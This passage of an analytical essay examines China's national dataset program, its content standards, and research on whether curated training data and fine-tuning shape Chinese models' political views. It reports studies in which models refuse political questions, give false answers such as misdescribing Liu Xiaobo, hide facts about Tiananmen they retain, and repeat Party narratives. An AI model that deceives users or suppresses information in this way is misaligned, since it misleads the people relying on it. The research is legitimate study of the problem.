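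The rules remove almost nothing from the turbine log. For text data, providers have to keep a library of ambiguous terms alongside the keyword list, presumably so that entries like the one about the gearbox aren't wrongly removed. The wind farm would worry mainly about trade secrets, which come under the commercial heading.

### What is binding, and on whom

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so neither document is binding by itself. TC609's evaluation rules have even lower status. The binding text is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in July 2023 by the CAC and six other departments, including the state planning commission, the NDA's parent body. Under the Measures, a company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the regulator (known as filing).

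The two standards are used at that stage. The Standardization Administration of China writes in the introduction to GB/T 45654 that the document supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company could in theory show that its service is safe in some other way, but that would be an unwise risk to its launch. The 5 percent limit and the duty to filter all data are in the main text, while the size of the keyword list is in an annex that is only for reference.

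CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's English text of the standard, cites cut-throat competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. However, its examples of the added detail are personal information and copyrighted works. The doubt is less convincing for political content, because the regulator has the most reason to enforce those rules and can catch a failure by asking the chatbot a few questions. Nobody outside the company can check a training corpus that way, so the rules on data probably depend heavily on the provider's own records.

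Both GB/T standards apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a wind farm that trains a fault detector for its own engineers. TC609's clause, in the wording that Hoffman quotes, has no such limit and covers any high-quality dataset for developing or training AI. The NDA's program therefore extends the political test to industrial data that the cyberspace regulator's standards don't cover. This is the best evidence for Hoffman's reading, although data such as bearing temperatures has very little political content to test.

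Neither the National Data Administration's April 2026 draft of the plan nor the twenty numbered articles of the final version contain a clause on core socialist values. The ethics article calls for a value orientation "based on benefit to society". A determined official could interpret that politically, but the NDA had a stock political phrase available and did not use it. Among the plan's 19 priority sectors, education and culture are likely to produce datasets full of opinions. Most of the others, such as meteorology, energy and transport, are less likely to.

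The content rules are also older than the plan. If the NDA cancelled the program, a company with a public chatbot would still have to filter its news archive the same way. TC609 seems to have borrowed approved language for its clause so that its rules would not conflict with those of a stronger regulator. Hoffman is right that the clause is political, but it is weak evidence that political control was the reason for building the datasets.

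### What the state can find and demand

Hoffman's second claim is better supported. It begins with the phrase "physically distributed, logically centralized", which the NDA uses for its national dataset system. She traces the phrase to a 2015 outline on big data, which used it to describe sharing records between government departments. One system built on that principle linked 118 central government bodies.

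The argument is that officials can use a catalogue to see which datasets exist and who holds them, and the data exchanges' logs to trace where a dataset went. On this argument, the Data Security Law of 2021 also obliges the exchanges, as holders of data, to hand it over when the police or the state security organs demand it. The wording of the NDA's final plan fits this reading, since 第一财经's copy calls for data to be manageable, controllable and traceable throughout its life.

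The legal power does not depend on the program, though. The duty to cooperate covers any organisation that holds data, so a hospital that has never listed a dataset owes the police the same help as one that has. A government plan on the safe circulation of data, *关于完善数据流通安全治理 更好促进数据要素市场化价值化的实施方案*, also requires firms to identify and declare "important data" and accept inspections. The searchable national catalogue helps investigators find datasets they might not otherwise know to demand.

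For now the list is short, and most data deals take place outside the exchanges, so the exchanges don't log them. The NDA also promotes privacy-preserving computing, which lets a buyer run calculations on data without seeing it. This does not protect the data's owner from an investigator with a legal order.

A separate project could matter more than this platform. According to CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, three ministries want a single catalogue by 2029 through which users can find and use most of China's public data, company disclosures and personal data. Construction does not begin until 2027, and the ministries have not decided who will enforce the plan.

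#### Public security and social credit

Hoffman expects some of the datasets to make the police and the social credit system more effective. The final sector list partly supports this, since it includes public security, urban governance and social credit. The plan's Chinese term for public security, 公共安全, is broader than the word for the police, 公安, and could include fire safety or crowd control. But emergency management has its own entry on the list, so the public security entry most naturally refers to policing.

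Social credit suits the methods the NDA recommends. One of these is to combine data from many sources and in many formats, and the records on a single company are spread across the courts, the tax office, the police and the market regulator. Hoffman says progress in linking these records has been uneven.

That effort also started before the dataset program. The Chinese government's action plan on social credit, *2024—2025年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, made one national platform the hub for credit records of every kind, from every region and on everyone the system covers. It also called for a high-quality store of credit data. In their 2025 opinion *关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, the general offices of the Party and the State Council presented social credit in economic terms, as a basic institution of the market economy, and began with whether governments and businesses keep their promises.

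Using these records to train models is new. The NDA's sector list does not indicate what such a model would do. It might help a bank decide which small firms to lend to. It could also rank every company in a province by its likelihood of breaking the rules, for inspectors who used to look companies up one at a time.

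## Whether curated data changes the values of Chinese models

If the political reading of the program is right, training on data that the state has graded for viewpoint should produce models that share the state's viewpoint. Under the industrial reading, the datasets teach models tasks such as spotting bad welds, and a chatbot's opinions about the Communist Party come from somewhere else. Researchers have tested Chinese models and the effect of Chinese state media on models, but none of these studies used the NDA's datasets, so the evidence on the program itself is indirect.

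### Four ways to shape a model's values

A developer can filter text about certain events out of the pre-training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, notes that keyword rules and website blocklists are good at removing particular facts, while trained classifiers can remove a whole viewpoint. Filtering a public dataset also affects every model later trained on it, whether or not the model's developer knows the data was filtered.

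Adding approved text may work better than removing unapproved text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on different mixes of text about AI. On one set of questions, a model trained on unfiltered text gave answers that the researchers classed as misaligned 45 percent of the time. Filtering the text lowered that to 31 percent, while keeping the unfiltered text and adding text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. The experiment did not concern China, and training data may not affect political opinions in the same way.

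Fine-tuning is the third way curated data can change a model's values, because the people who write or rank the answers follow a rulebook. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small number of ideologically slanted training examples shifted a model's positions, even on other topics.

Last, a company can put filters around a finished model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), software on DeepSeek's servers monitors questions and answers in the company's official app and interrupts or overwrites replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it elsewhere without those filters.

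| Route | Who mainly controls it | What the NDA program adds |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pre-training text | Developers, under the CAC's rules | TC609's compliance clause, for datasets that seek a grade |
| Adding approved text | Developers and media organisations | Little so far, though education and culture are among its sectors |
| Fine-tuning and labelling | Developers | Labelling cities, expert labellers and industry datasets |
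| Filters on a running service | The company that runs it | Nothing |

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five others less than 3 percent. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

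If the models had learned this reticence only from Chinese text, they should be much more reticent in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was far smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu think companies restrict their models on purpose to satisfy the regulator, but they caution that their comparison can't prove it. The language test is a little weaker than it looks, because models apply some of what they learn in one language to others.

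The Baichuan model that refused 60 percent of the questions dates from 2023, before the NDA's dataset program existed, so the program can't explain its refusals. ChatGLM, which refused only 10 percent, came out before the Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That timing may explain its openness, but its academic roots may explain it just as well.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the city was Beijing or Shanghai than when it was Washington or an invented town. They were also less likely to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government. This pattern is what one would expect from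 rules written out of concern about collective action in China, rather than from general caution.

The broader comparison by Liu and colleagues is much less convincing. They compared models' reluctance on political requests with their reluctance on other harmful requests, and estimated that the difference was 18 percentage points larger for Chinese models than for American ones. But randomly shuffling the national labels produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

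The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). One model, DeepSeek V3.1, repeated misleading Party narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reports about 7 percent in English and 26 percent in Chinese. CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, but the academic results show the same pattern.

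The language of the question makes a big difference in CAISI's results but a modest one in Pan and Xu's, possibly because they measured different things. A rule about what to refuse can apply in any language, but a model most easily produces a stock phrase about national unity in the language in which it appeared in the training data. Companies may also be stricter in Chinese because their regulator focuses on Chinese output. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from China, Russia and the West and found that censorship mostly fits the provider's domestic audience.

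Counting refusals also understates suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1, found few outright refusals but substantial suppression in the model's answers.

### State media in the training text

The best evidence that approved text can change a model comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers can use for pre-training. They looked for documents that share long runs of words with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a state app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

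About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not keep official phrasing out by blocking official websites.

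The researchers then trained copies of Llama 2, an American open-weight model, further on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. Every copy then got the same standard fine-tuning in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but a weaker one. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China is a democratic country.

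This shows that the second route works with surprisingly little text, but not how strongly it works in a Chinese model. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles made up a large part of its training data on Chinese politics. A developer who mixes the same articles into trillions of words of other Chinese text should expect a smaller effect. Officials also wrote these articles to persuade people, unlike records such as maintenance logs.

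The influence also reaches models from companies that no Chinese agency regulates. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government about 75 percent of the time, compared with about half the time on other subjects. Messing, a co-author of the study, has since repeated the main tests on newer models, and all of them still give more pro-government answers in Chinese. Of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

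So the Chinese state already puts its views into training data by publishing a great deal of freely available text and censoring the alternatives, and it doesn't need a dataset catalogue to do this.

### Before and after fine-tuning

DeepSeek's lead in English suggests that Chinese web text is not the only cause. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) investigated at which stage a model starts to take sides. The researchers compared seven pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a base model, which has only been through pre-training, and the chat model that the same company made from it. Both versions read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as an aircraft shot down after crossing a border, and had to pick which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' names and roles so that a model could not score as pro-China just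 by siding with defenders.

Zero is neutral on this scale. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, which is indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 as a chat model, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. The three Western models all shifted against China between their base and chat versions.

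The other Chinese models make a messier picture:

| Chinese model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four models moved towards China, but only Qwen ended up clearly on its side, and Yi moved slightly the other way. Zhipu's base model behaved so oddly that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some fine-tuning. If the same state-approved data were setting these models' values, those values should be more alike. All four models also came out before the NDA launched its work on datasets in February 2025.

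The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. It covers only seven pairs, and the models are small. Multiple-choice questions may also fail to reveal a base model's leanings. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before answering, its score fell to +0.84 and it chose China only about half the time. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where one would expect the strongest effects.

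The result is compatible with that of Waight and colleagues. Scripted news contains far more material relevant to whether the National People's Congress represents the people than to who was right about a fictional aircraft. A base model could easily be neutral about the aircraft but use many official phrases about the Congress.

Other evidence suggests that much of the censorship is added after pre-training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Qwen3 models often give false answers about Tiananmen or Falun Gong but occasionally give correct ones, so whatever filtering Alibaba did had not removed the facts. Some of DeepSeek's censorship may happen outside the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 China-related questions to DeepSeek-R1 and found that its answers differed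 markedly from those of a mostly Western set of models, but that those of the Amazon-hosted version did not.

This complicates both readings of the program. Fine-tuning seems to be the stage that can most change a model's politics, and also the stage where specialist, expertly labelled data is most useful. The NDA is therefore paying for data at the right stage for political control, but most of that data is the wrong kind. A company teaching a chatbot how to discuss Taiwan needs example answers about Taiwan, not chest scans.

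### Projects that do aim at values

Some training text is chosen for its values, but most of the visible effort to do this lies outside the NDA. *MediaGPT* (2023) describes a model for Chinese newsrooms, pre-trained on about 250 gigabytes of text. Its developers used everything that influential Chinese outlets had published since about 2000, along with material from English-language outlets with official backgrounds. The project predates the dataset program. Its corpus is about a fiftieth the size of the average dataset in the NDA's June 2026 count, so the petabyte totals don't show how much of this kind of material exists.

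The CAC has intervened more directly. Pan and Xu cite its public report on a campaign against the misuse of AI between April and July 2025. During the campaign, Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for crawling the web, while other companies improved their software for blocking sensitive content. The CAC was thus addressing both training data and model outputs, without using the NDA's catalogue or grades.

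In December 2025 the CAC went further with a draft rule on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots that imitate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. In the draft, it asked providers to train on datasets that conform to core socialist values. The German news site heise listed those values among the draft's main themes, along with data protection and users' wellbeing. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). According to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, five departments issued them: the CAC, the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The NDA is not among them, although its parent body, the planning commission, is.

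The draft's wording is stronger than a ban on harmful content. A football report would pass a filter for forbidden content, but it is hard to say whether it "conforms" to patriotism and harmony. If the final measures keep that wording, companies that make AI companions will have a reason to buy text certified as conforming, and the NDA's grading system could one day provide that certification. This would connect the two agencies' work, which nothing in the NDA's plan currently does.

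TC260's standards likewise deal with "value alignment data" more than the NDA's plan does. Not everyone in China favors controlling models through their training data. Lin Tao, a political scientist, argued in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2025 that Chinese training data is too scarce and too low in quality, and recommended being lenient about training data and strict about model output.

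### The 60 percent claim

In August 2025 the NDA announced that Chinese data made up more than 60 percent of the training data for most Chinese models, and 80 percent for some. *The proportion of Chinese data used for training AI models* (2025) brought the figures to English readers. Its publisher, gmt8press, is one of the aggregators that misname the agency.

If the 60 percent figure is accurate and refers to Chinese-language text, and if that text resembles the Chinese part of CulturaX, state-coordinated documents would make up about 1 percent of such a model's training data (60 percent of 1.64 percent). The share could well be higher in practice, because a company that filters out criticism of the Party keeps the official version. Even at 1 percent overall, these documents could make up a large part of the training data on a subject like the Party Congress.

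This English version of the announcement leaves out most of the details needed to judge it. It doesn't name the models or specify whether the 60 percent is a share of words, files or bytes, or whether it covers pre-training or fine-tuning. It also doesn't show that any of the data came through the NDA's program. Chinese-language text isn't necessarily state-approved, since people also write Chinese in Taipei and Singapore.

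A high share of Chinese text in the training data doesn't determine a model's political leanings either. Qwen 2.5's base model scored as neutral, although Bladon and Bent describe it as trained mainly on Chinese-language data.

### What industrial data can carry

Most of the NDA's datasets have no political content, so training on them is unlikely to make a model favor the Party. This is the simplest objection to the political reading. In August 2025 the agency published 104 model cases. The Jiangsu government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025) lists those from its province, including a China Mobile dataset for models used in research and development and a dataset for inspecting power plants.

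This is right about chatbots, but values can enter a model without any opinions in the data. If a power company leaves embarrassing accidents out of its records, a model trained on them will underestimate the danger to its workers. Expert labels also contain judgements. Another of Jiangsu's cases is a dataset of public credit files, and somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as untrustworthy before a model can learn from such files. If the official definition includes petitioning the government too often, the model will learn to treat frequent petitioning as a sign of untrustworthiness, just as it does unpaid debts.

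The same could happen with the public security datasets in the national plan. If labellers followed a rule to mark any large group outside a government building as an "abnormal gathering", a camera system trained on their labels would flag a queue of unpaid workers there as a hazard. The audits of Chinese models would not catch this because they test models by asking questions, which a camera system can't answer.
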